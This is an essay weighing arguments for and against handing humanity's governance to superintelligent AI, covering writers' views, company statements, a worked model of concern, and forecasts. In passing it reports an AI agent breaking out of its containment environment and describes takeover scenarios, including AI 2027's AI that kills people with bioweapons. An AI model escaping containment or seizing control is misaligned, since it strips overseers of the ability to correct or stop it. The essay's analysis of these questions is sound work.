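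On these guesses, if an optimal world is worth 100, an unguided one is worth less than 1. A handoff with a 2 per cent chance of the optimal world and a 98 per cent chance of a worthless one would have an expected value of 2, at least twice that of keeping control. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble, and would first want strong evidence that the AIs were safe. But anyone who believes the figures should be willing to take enormous risks with the human future. Those who share Crawford's view that there is no universal scale of value have no reason to believe them.

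Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that people would do the right thing even if AIs told them what it was. One example is the "repugnant conclusion", the idea that a vast population of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of very happy ones. If the people in charge learned that they ought to create such a world, they probably wouldn't. Bentham's Bulldog sees this as a reason to hand control to AIs, while most humanists would see it as a strong reason not to. On this point, the argument is closer to Shiller's than to Alexander's.

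Before any handoff, Bentham's Bulldog would look for six things:

- **Alignment:** strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either from good behaviour when they could get away with misbehaving or from looking inside them.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** a real interest in moral truth, which professional philosophers could help to judge.
- **No lock-in:** a willingness to go on revising their values.
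- **Coherence:** stable preferences that change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence:** immense superiority to people before they take over most decisions.
- **Testing:** success in smaller roles, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make the most important decisions in consultation with AI.

This plan is much more careful than giving control to the first superintelligence that seems friendly. But two of its conditions are hard to combine, because tests for alignment can show at best what an AI values at the handoff, and Bentham's Bulldog wants an AI whose values will change afterwards. People would have to trust a process of reflection whose results they couldn't foresee and might hate.

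Bentham's Bulldog has several replies to the worry that handing control to AI would disenfranchise humanity. Representative democracy is already a kind of handoff, since voters give power to politicians. On some views, a system of government is good because of the quality of its decisions, regardless of who makes them. Without a handoff, people might deny any say to digital minds, who could be far more numerous than humans. One promising route would be to give AIs political rights and let them gradually outvote humans, which would fit the liberal tradition of extending rights to everyone whose welfare matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats much the same process as a danger.

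Voters can safely give politicians power mainly because they can remove them, so the comparison with democracy supports only a handoff that people can undo. The point about digital minds is stronger. If AIs have interests, it would be unjust for humans to decide everything for them, but letting AIs decide everything for humans would be an odd remedy. Bentham's Bulldog offers a compromise that would avoid some of these problems, in which people keep the resources near Earth and run them by present human values, while AIs use distant parts of space to create as much value as they can.

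### Democracy, consent and usefulness

Teslo published *Handing over humanity* in November 2026, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. An employee of a large AI company had told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. But he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he couldn't see where else humanity would go. He considered benevolent AI rule much better than what he feared most, which was that everyone might die. He supports a handover because of what he expects to happen. His remarks reveal little about his values, which could be entirely consistent with Crawford's manifesto.

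Teslo objects that even the happy version leaves people no self-determination. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under a godlike AI. People could still vote, but unless their votes could bind the AI, they would only be making suggestions, like a school council that can ask for better lunches while the head teacher decides. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, as Alexander's proposal requires.

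Governments could answer her question about consent by holding a referendum. Suppose 70 per cent of the world voted for a handover. Ordinary elections also leave a minority under a government it opposed, but only for a few years, and that minority can try to win the next election. After a permanent handover, the other 30 per cent could never vote to reverse it, and neither could anyone born later. A large majority would make a temporary handover legitimate, but it is doubtful that any majority could legitimise a permanent one.

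Teslo also worries that people would have no way to be useful to one another. She has found almost no satisfying account of what would replace work, and even human relationships seem uncertain to her. A nurse who goes home tired after helping twelve patients has something that a generous income wouldn't replace. But this is mainly an objection to automation. If AI did all the nursing, the nurse would lose the same thing whether a human parliament or an AI president governed. People could also stay useful in ways that don't depend on being the best at something, as grandparents and football coaches do. A handover would take away one kind of usefulness, that of citizens who work together to run their country, which matters a lot to some people and very little to others.

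Teslo is less clearly a progress writer than Crawford. Parekh describes her as a scientist and writer, and she says she is used to hearing pessimism from people who oppose the technology itself, though she doesn't seem to be one of them. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which she complains that "for the first time, the stated goal of tech is to reduce human agency", unlike nearly all earlier technology. This is close to Crawford's account of history and suggests that they object to a handover for the same reason. The post is weak evidence that humanism explains her objection, though, because she wrote it during the argument about handovers. Her claim is also overstated, since several leading AI companies say their goal is to increase human agency.

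### No single will to obey

Jack Despain Zhou, who writes the blog Tracing Woodgrains, doesn't think a benevolent AI ruler is possible even in principle. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. No complex mind has a single will. Each person, group and AI is a coalition of wills that struggle with one another.
2. Humanity therefore has no single will that an AI could discover and carry out.
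3. No settlement lets every side win, so a permanent peace would have permanent losers.
4. Those losers would be right to reject their own disempowerment.
5. People should therefore never give one force authority over everyone.

Half the residents of a port might want a container terminal while the other half want a quiet harbour. If the terminal's supporters win, their opponents can campaign to limit the noise, win back the council or at least block a second terminal. Zhou thinks this kind of conflict is often productive. Even a benevolent AI would have to disappoint some residents permanently if its decision could never be reversed.

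The argument is strong against Alexander's "God" but weaker against more limited AI rule. Human governments also fail to satisfy everybody, and an AI wouldn't have to be perfectly aligned to do better. It could even preserve the conflicts that Zhou values by letting each port decide for itself. A parliament of AIs could represent people who disagree, much as Bentham's Bulldog's imaginary parliament gives seats to rival moral theories. Zhou could reply that supporters of a theory with a fifth of the seats might still lose every vote that mattered to them. But the rules could protect minorities, as human constitutions do. Zhou's case is therefore most convincing against a permanent handover to a single ruler, but a handover could also be temporary or divide power among several AIs.

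Zhou adds that everyone who seeks power puts their own interests first, whatever they claim. This may not be true of an AI, which might not want to rule, but it is a sensible assumption about the people who would build the AI and write its instructions.

He also gives an example of how an AI can change the people it serves. Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 can often identify him from ten or twelve messages in his conversations with Claude, and he is rather proud that his style is so distinctive. But in conference talks, videos and emails he increasingly hears Claude's voice instead of the speaker's, which he compares to a parasitic fungus that has taken over millions of hosts. He admits that a few people use language models to make something original.

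These are one writer's impressions, but they point to a serious problem for a handover. Supporters want an AI that gives people what they want. If everyone takes advice from the same AI, it will also influence what they want, so their happiness with its rule after thirty years would prove much less.

Zhou has a daughter on the way, and he doesn't want her to grow up in a future that somebody else designed. He wrote the essay partly to put "I do not consent" on record, and partly in the hope that an AI given power over humanity might remember such words and hand the power back. If Alexander's godlike AI were aligned with people like Zhou or Crawford and were told to arrange the world as it saw fit, it might indeed leave most of the arranging to them.

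### The missing alternative

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doesn't want a handover either, but he thinks its critics have nothing better to offer. In his view, every alternative he knows of either involves something worse or would soon fall apart, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. Most AI companies know that people don't want a handover. He describes their approach as "The Plan is No Plan", because he thinks they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody will work something out later.

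The best alternative he discusses comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by monitoring AIs closely and keeping aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones. Misaligned AIs would then never be strong enough, relative to aligned ones, to endanger the world. Barak agrees that this won't happen at the present pace. It would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one or enforce it.

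Human control might be unstable. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" observes that organisations have done well over the past few decades by working with machines, and that they tend to give more and more of themselves to that process, whatever their aims. This is the mechanism behind gradual disempowerment. Parekh would like billions of AIs to work for eight billion people, instead of one or two AIs running everything. That would address Zhou's fear of a single ruler, but people could still lose control to many competing AIs.

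The same competition would threaten a careful handover. If companies can't keep a cap on progress because rivals would overtake them, they will also struggle to wait until their AIs have passed all six of Bentham's Bulldog's tests. People who think human control is unstable should therefore expect a rushed handover, which strengthens the case for not building superintelligence.

A ban would also be hard to maintain, because any country that broke it could hope for an enormous advantage. It would be easier to verify than a rule that humans must stay in charge, though, since inspectors can find a huge data centre more easily than they can find out whether the official who signed an order really made the decision. But even if Mowshowitz is right that no third option would last, his argument gives critics a reason to oppose superintelligence rather than to welcome being ruled by it.

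### What the companies said in November 2026

By the end of November, leaders of several AI companies had publicly rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, wrote that we "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out the company's position on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people must preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future", which is consistent with Crawford's view. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them more strongly, saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than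 build it in a way that gave up human control. If they mean it, they value agency above everything superintelligence could do for people's health and wealth.

One proposal would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

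OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were always choosing between ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Perplexity is easy to compare across models if they are all tested on the same text, split up in the same way. But language models already predict text better than people do, so the score can't directly measure how far a model exceeds people at persuasion or military planning, and it doesn't measure who is in control.

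Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if governments or rival companies can agree on real thresholds, but about right if each company can move its own. OpenAI can cite one sacrifice. Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company suspended work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of the closed environment meant to contain it.

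Anthropic's position caused more argument. On 25 November, Mills reported for Axios that many people inside the company thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls this view a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles. Mills also described a company slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, containing the words "utopia ruled by god in a box".

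Mills then listed remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February 2026 that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That month he also said democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. In 2024 he suggested that AIs might one day lead scientific research and give orders to human researchers. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagined an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps on the basis of human values. But Mills also quoted him as saying there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

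Amodei answered the same day. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes the opening of his post, where he calls it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and says he has written hundreds of pages on the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. He added that we should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Castro reports that he compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he considers wrong even if it makes decisions more efficiently. Amodei thus directly rejects the idea that government is only a service.

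He opposed handing government to AI but often supported letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought people might need to limit AI's role in building more powerful AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that he accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talked about human control while selling much the same products. Anthropic had gone public the week before, so everyone involved had commercial reasons to sound reassuring.

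Commentators disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz says the denial fits everything he knows of Amodei's public statements, and calls the original framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI to write code has already given it some decisions to make. He traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it had full approval. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh gives a possible example, the co-founder Tom Brown, who spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

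Most of those remarks fit Amodei's distinction between tasks and government. Someone can want AI to make medical decisions, or even to aim weapons, while wanting elected people to decide what medicine to pay for and when to go to war. The passage about distributing resources is the exception, because deciding who gets what is much of what governments do. He offered it as one possible future and did not recommend it. On this evidence, it is fairer to take him at his word about what he wants, and to doubt whether his distinction would hold up. An AI that ran the hospitals, laboratories, army and economy as separate tasks would leave an elected government with little to do.

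Lovely makes the more basic objection that Amodei can't favour a truly democratic approach while trying to build machines that replace people, because nobody voted for that and nobody would. People seldom vote on new technologies, but few technologies have threatened to make voters unnecessary. The same objection applies to OpenAI. Both OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, promise that people will control the future while deciding, without asking most of them, how soon superintelligence arrives.

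Some people reject a handover for reasons unrelated to progress or its purpose. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told Axios that in Genesis God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents".

### Handovers that people could take back

Crawford already accepts something close to a limited handover, with AIs as managers and humanity as the board of directors. Democracies delegate in the same way on a smaller scale when they let central banks set interest rates. Elected politicians wrote the law that gives the bank its job and can rewrite it, though they don't approve each rate change. A humanist who values agency has no reason to object if an AI takes over such a job on the same terms.

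A permanent handover raises a problem that a reversible one doesn't, even if people choose it freely. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that respect for freedom doesn't require us to let people sell themselves into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that was the reason for respecting their choice. A humanist can make the same argument against humanity voting to give up control permanently. Humanists who care mainly about health and happiness could still accept the handover if they were sure the AI would stay benevolent, but they would have good reason to want a way to take back control in case it didn't.

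For that way out to work, people would need to notice that something was wrong, agree to end the arrangement, get the AI to step down, and run things themselves afterwards. If each step independently had a 90 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only about 66 per cent of the time. Each step could also become less likely to succeed the longer the AI ruled. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People in that position might not notice a failure, and an AI that controlled most of what they read could persuade them that there wasn't one.

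An AI that controlled the police and the power supply could also ignore a vote to remove it, and no constitution could stop it. A humanist should therefore insist that people keep some of that physical control from the start. This is easier in a limited handover, such as one where an AI runs the tax system but not the army. Keeping that control also means giving up some of the benefits of AI government, since people will do their part of the work more slowly and less well.

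The terms of the handover could make it easier to take power back. If an AI's authority ended every ten years unless people voted to renew it, doing nothing would return power to humans, and each generation would have a chance to refuse. The votes would mean little if nobody remembered how to govern, so human officials would have to keep running some courts, budgets and ministries themselves, as airline pilots still land by hand to keep in practice.

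## How values and forecasts combine into concern about AI

Two people can think a permanent handover to AI would be equally bad but worry about it to very different degrees, because only one of them expects it to happen. Similarly, most airline passengers think a crash would be terrible but worry little because they consider one unlikely.

### A simple model of concern

Suppose someone gives a future governed by humans a value of 100 and rates the other three outcomes on the same scale. Their concern is the value they expect to lose:

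concern = p₁ × (100 − v₁) + p₂ × (100 − v₂) + p₃ × (100 − v₃)

Each p is the probability of an outcome, and each v is the value the person gives that outcome. Outcome 1 is extinction without heirs, outcome 2 is replacement by valuable heirs, and outcome 3 is comfort without control. An outcome that someone rates above 100 counts as a gain and lowers their concern.

In this invented example, three people agree on the probabilities of four outcomes and disagree only about what each outcome is worth. They give a 5 per cent chance to extinction without heirs, 5 per cent to replacement by valuable heirs, 20 per cent to comfort without control and the remaining 70 per cent to government by humans.

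| Person | Extinction without heirs | Replacement by valuable heirs | Comfort without control | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanist who values agency | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 + 5 + 16 = 26 |
| Humanist who values only well-being | 0 | 0 | 90 | 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 |
| Successionist | 0 | 120 | 100 | 5 − 1 + 0 = 4 |

The agency humanist is more than six times as concerned as the successionist, although they expect the same things to happen. Most of the agency humanist's concern comes from the house by the lake, which hardly bothers the well-being humanist. The two humanists' levels of concern are further apart (14 points) than those of the well-being humanist and the successionist (8 points).

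If the agency humanist instead thinks all three outcomes are only a tenth as likely, their concern falls to 2.6, below the successionist's 4. They would still call a comfortable future without human control a catastrophe, but an observer who looked only at how worried people were would conclude that the successionist cared more about keeping humans in charge.

Forecasts can easily matter more than values in this model. With the original probabilities, the agency humanist's concern can't go above 30 unless they consider some outcome worse than extinction. But people's estimates of the danger can differ by a factor of a hundred. Values also make no difference to concern about extinction without heirs, since all three people rate that outcome at 0. If it were the only danger and had a 30 per cent chance, all three would score 30.

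Beliefs about machine consciousness affect the forecast too. If the successionist decided that the AI heirs would feel nothing, the 5 per cent chance of valuable heirs would be added to the chance of extinction without heirs, and the successionist's concern would rise from 4 to 10. The humanists' scores wouldn't change, because the humanists already rated both outcomes at 0.

The model multiplies values by probabilities, so we can't say what share of someone's concern comes from their values, just as we can't say what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

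### What the model leaves out

The successionist's score includes a 1-point deduction for the chance that AI heirs would be better than us. This treats a benefit to future machines as compensation for a risk to living people. Someone who believes in rights that nobody may trade away would refuse the deduction, just as they would refuse to let a town poison a resident to turn the house into a library. Cowen, who treats human rights as close to absolute, would have good reason to object. The model also gives replacement the same value whether the last humans die of old age or the AIs kill them. We could split replacement into two outcomes, but no number on a 100-point scale can represent an inviolable right.

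The scale also doesn't show how much people think is at stake. In 2021 Crawford posted *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* ("XR" stands for existential risk) on a forum for effective altruists. He pictured humanity in a car on the highway of progress. People worried about existential risk want a better grip on the steering wheel before the car goes faster, while progress writers think it is already slowing down and want to speed it up again.

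One reply asked whether the journey was a road trip or a house move. On a road trip, time is short and too much caution means seeing very little, but people moving somewhere for good don't much mind arriving late, as long as they arrive. Two humanists could both have a concern of 26 even if "100" means the next century to one and trillions of future lives to the other, but the second would have much more reason to drop everything else and work on the problem.

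The model also leaves out the harm that worry can do. In a 2018 newspaper essay, Pinker argues that false alarms can cause disasters. His examples are the mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which set off an arms race, and the weapons Saddam Hussein didn't have, which were used to justify the invasion of Iraq. People who think humanity is doomed may also see no point in making sacrifices for its future. A humanist could therefore have humanist reasons to keep other people calm, at least if the danger is small.

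### Pinker and Alexander

Crawford borrowed his definition of humanism from Steven Pinker, so Pinker almost certainly counts as a humanist. In *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), Pinker called Nietzsche's philosophy the opposite of humanism because it implies that most human lives are worth nothing. He particularly disliked a passage about sacrificing the mass of mankind to "a single stronger species of man". He would probably dislike the idea of a stronger species of machine at least as much.

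Pinker also cares about choice. The writer Alain de Botton told him that Switzerland was not a worthy model for the world, because its health and prosperity don't guarantee that the Swiss will appreciate Proust. Pinker suggested that the rest of the world might want the chance to decide that for themselves. The family by the lake would have lost the choice he values, though his reply falls short of saying that humanity must govern civilisation.

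Pinker didn't expect any of this to happen. In the 2018 essay, he compared the fear of annihilation by AI to the fear of the Y2K bug, which was supposed to make computers mistake the year 2000 for 1900 and bring down planes and power stations. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars preparing, and countries that hadn't prepared had no problems either. He thought people who expected AI to seize power were confusing intelligence with dominance, two traits that evolution happened to combine in humans. He argued that people who expected AI to destroy us by accident had to believe that its designers would be brilliant enough to build it but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also had to believe that the AI could rewire brains but would misunderstand a simple instruction.

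These are reasonable objections to the idea of a sudden takeover by a power-hungry or blundering machine, but gradual disempowerment requires only that companies and governments find they no longer need people. Pinker's point about testing is also weaker if developers are racing one another. In *Enlightenment Wars* he wrote that AI "is a tool, which serves at our pleasure", which assumes that people stay in control. He also cited experts who were badly wrong in thinking that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, had reached its limits.

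Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs more than truth. He wrote that he and Alexander agreed on "almost everything", but that most scenarios of AI doom were "preposterous". The first of his four arguments was that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can keep rising from animals to humans to machines. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

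In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that his argument relies only on the ordinary sense of "intelligent". He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will overtake us. He adds that intellectual abilities tend to go together, as researchers have found in people, other primates and rats. The AIs that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training, so a mechanism can still be good at nearly everything.

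Alexander also reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 both joined an argument about why GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two. Alexander expected later models to get such questions right, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered them easily, and more recently an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Alexander won this part of the argument, but his conclusion also requires that the machines have harmful aims and get the chance to act on them, and higher test scores can't establish either.

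On 23 November, Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It begins with AI 2027, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI that seems safe cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. The agency humanist would date the catastrophe to the day people lost the ability to stop the AI, perhaps while everyone was celebrating the cures, whereas the well-being humanist would date it to the release of the weapons.

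Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Pinker had made the same point in 2018, writing that a probability for a rare event in a complex system mostly reflects how confident the forecaster feels. This is a good reason to distrust Alexander's exact figures, but not to replace them with something close to zero, because calling the risk "preposterous" is also an estimate of probability.

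Some progress writers sympathise with Pinker's doubts about the reasoning. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (March 2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-founded, quoted his complaint that worriers build long chains of abstract reasoning from "one dubious assumption after another". The post called him harsh but added that "my view is not far from his". Long chains do deserve suspicion, because six independent assumptions that each have a 70 per cent chance of being true have only about a 12 per cent chance of all being true. A 12 per cent chance of extinction would still be terrifying, but at 40 per cent each the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent, so a lot depends on how dubious each assumption is.

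Robbins mentions one difference in values, which is that Pinker calls concern about the suffering of AIs "depraved" while Alexander takes the possibility seriously. Pinker's humanism includes animals but apparently not today's machines. Alexander would also accept successors that met his conditions, yet he is the one who is alarmed. In the model, a 25 per cent chance of extinction without heirs is enough to give him a score of 25, even if no other outcome troubles him.

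However, Alexander's odds are for human extinction, and he may think some of the AIs that killed us would be conscious, which wouldn't make the killing acceptable to him. Daniel Faggella may have a similar fear, since campaigning for a "worthy" successor implies that others would be unworthy, but we can't infer from the word how likely he thinks unworthy successors are.

### Technology optimists who are worried

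Michael Nielsen is a scientist who worked on AI from 2011 to 2015 and wrote a book about neural networks. He later became so worried about AI that he considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist and taking the book offline. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks how to gain the benefits of science with enough safety for "a healthy, flourishing civilization". That goal sounds humanist, and he writes repeatedly about danger to humanity, although the phrase could also describe a civilisation without humans.

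Nielsen's main fear is what he calls a recipe for ruin, a simple and cheap set of instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Instructions for making a new pathogen might be one. Nobody knows such a recipe today, but he thinks people will probably discover one eventually and that superintelligence will speed up the discovery. The danger doesn't require the AI to disobey anyone. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons to kill nearly everyone, would be more dangerous with a perfectly obedient superintelligence than with a rebellious one.

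In Nielsen's experience, people who worry about extinction tend to think such recipes exist, and people who dismiss the worry tend to think they don't. He suspects this comes from professional training. Physicists and chemists have learned how much power is hidden in ordinary matter, while economists have learned much more about scarcity. But scientific training doesn't guarantee the right intuition. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. It seems absurd, to someone who doesn't know a great deal of modern physics, that bringing together two lumps of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city.

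This explanation is based on forecasts, and it fits Nielsen well. His fear is weak evidence that he is a humanist, because a successionist has just as much reason to fear a plague that kills everyone before AI successors exist.

Nielsen also sees why the two sides find it hard to persuade each other. Sceptics ask for a detailed account of what a superintelligence would do. Nobody can fully provide one, because if a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it didn't require superhuman intelligence. He has a point, but people could use the same excuse for almost any fear about superintelligence, however weak.

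Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is less certain than most people in this argument. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he claims only "medium confidence" and thinks anyone with more is "totally crazy". He describes two common forecasts and the reaction that naturally goes with each. Some people expect AI to be about as important as the industrial revolution, so they want everyone to share it, rather than have a small group in one country decide who gets what. Others think that within three years superintelligence might be able to destroy the world, so they are appalled that people who agree with them are still building it. Someone could switch from one reaction to the other because their forecast changed, even if their values stayed the same.

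Buterin is uneasy about racing towards superintelligence. Alexander wants to keep open the option of what he calls "plan C", in which the companies that care most about safety build up a lead, pause when AI is about to become extremely dangerous, use the time to make one AI as safe as possible, and release it just before their rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is almost the same in practice as a nationalist plan to win the race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys decide that they should reach superintelligence first. Pinker's example of the missile gap fits this worry, because fear of what a rival might build can drive a race even if the rival is further behind than people think.

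Buterin's objection rests on the moral rule that we should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. The rule limits how people may pursue their aims, but a successionist could follow it as sincerely as a humanist, so it doesn't show which Buterin is. His disagreement with Alexander also shows that two worried people can want different things. Alexander opposes "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think their AI company is recklessly endangering the world should quit immediately and warn the media and governments.

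### Crawford and Collier on forecasts and regulation

In their 2024 letters, Collier and Crawford disagree about whether anyone should estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Crawford says progress writers are more likely to invoke Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's idea that some situations have too many unknowns for a meaningful probability. He adds that people who expect to steer the distant future don't know nearly enough about it.

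Collier doesn't claim to know what the world will look like in a million years, and suspects that most estimates of p(doom) are wrong. But she points out that the main arguments about AI concern existing technology and how it might develop over the next few years or decades. She argues that calling this unknowable means saying we can't tell whether we are heading for the singularity or another few centuries of business as usual. She would find it more plausible if someone said the evidence against doom is overwhelming, because they could then argue about the evidence.

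Collier also mentions an old essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people might need to build advanced AI sooner so it could protect them from self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford considers this a great example of how hard the future is to predict. I agree, but uncertainty alone isn't reassuring. Suppose the agency humanist knows only that the true probabilities are between one-tenth of the invented ones and double them. Their concern could then be anything from 2.6 to 52, which doesn't justify either calm or panic.

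The replies to Crawford's 2021 post suggest that the two movements differ less over values than he had feared. He had wondered whether people worried about existential risk would accept any sacrifice for the tiniest reduction in it. One respondent estimated that AI safety researchers could reduce the total risk by about 3 percentage points, which is far from tiny. Another said that huge sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions would be wrong. Crawford answered that if everyone agreed to weigh costs and benefits, "it just comes down to our estimates of those things". This overlooks the possibility that the two sides care about future generations to different degrees, but much of their disagreement was about estimates.

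People who agree about the danger may still disagree about regulation. In the 2024 letters, Crawford wants companies to test AI models thoroughly before releasing them, monitor them afterwards and plan ahead for more capable ones. His model is Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers helped make fires much rarer by spending years working out how to test electrical parts and building materials. But he doesn't want a new government agency to approve AI systems, or anyone to need a licence for chips or large training runs. He fears this would slow progress and require a frightening amount of surveillance.

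Collier, who works among AI safety researchers, has no fixed position on any of these measures. She thinks that overregulating American nuclear power was a terrible mistake, but that competent regulators can be good for an industry, as they have been for aviation. She is also interested in making technology safer without regulation. One example is using germicidal ultraviolet light against airborne diseases, which Crawford is also eager to see.

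The model can show why someone more concerned about AI may be less supportive of regulating it. Suppose a licensing scheme halved all three dangers. The agency humanist would gain 13 points from the reduced danger, but would oppose the scheme if they expected to lose 15 through lost progress and new government powers. The successionist would gain only 2 points, but would support the scheme if they expected to lose 1. Someone who values agency also has a particular reason to count surveillance as a harm, because governments can take away people's agency without AI.

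Robbins finds the opposite pattern in the quarrel between Pinker and Alexander. Their estimates of the danger differ widely, but both want regulation rather than a ban. They differ over details, since Alexander wants limits on computing power, which would probably require some of the controls Crawford objects to.

### What a few writers can show

These writers don't divide neatly into worried humanists and untroubled successionists.

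| Writer | Is their standard humanist? | Are they alarmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford | Yes | Concerned, but won't give a probability |
| Pinker | Yes | No, though he accepts that AI has real dangers |
| Nielsen | Probably | Yes |
| Buterin | Unclear | Yes, especially about a race |
| Collier | Partly, since she is close to being a utilitarian | Yes, but thinks p(doom) gives false precision |
| Alexander | Partly, since he could accept good successors | Yes |
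| Faggella | No | Unclear |

A few cases like these can refute a simple rule. Pinker is a humanist who isn't alarmed about AI, so humanism doesn't always lead to alarm. Nor is alarm limited to people who insist on a human future, since Alexander doesn't insist on one and is alarmed anyway. But Pinker doesn't refute the explanation under test, because he has said only that he doesn't expect AI to subjugate us or wipe us out. He hasn't said that he wouldn't mind if it did.

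The table can't be used to estimate how strongly humanism affects concern, because its writers were chosen for being interesting. Suppose that 400 of 500 humanist writers are alarmed, but only 150 of 500 other writers are. Humanists are then far more likely to be alarmed (80 per cent against 30 per cent). But someone who wanted varied examples might choose one alarmed and one calm writer from each group, and humanism would seem to make no difference. Choosing only Crawford and Faggella could make humanism seem to fully explain who is alarmed.

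Well-known writers on AI are also an unusual group. Pinker wrote a long essay in November, but most people who aren't very worried about AI never write about it. To measure the effect of humanism, researchers would need to choose people without knowing their views, then ask how likely each outcome is and, separately, how bad it would be.

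## Other explanations and what surveys can show

Humanist writers may differ from successionists in other ways, and one of those differences could be the real reason they disagree. Some people may accept AI succession because they think nobody can stop it, or because accepting it makes them more comfortable with their work. Others may accept it because they are calmer by nature or own shares in an AI company.

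### Resignation

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, thinks many people in the AI industry expect machines to take over without wanting them to. In a Harvard lecture in October 2026, he called this expectation a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that it exists not "because people agree it is good" but "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable". Ball adapted the lecture for OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views are his own.

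The intuition seems to depend on reasoning like this:

1. AI will become more intelligent and capable than people.
2. It will then be better than people at running companies and governments.
3. Organisations run by AI will outcompete those run by people.
4. AI will therefore end up in charge, whether anyone likes it or not.

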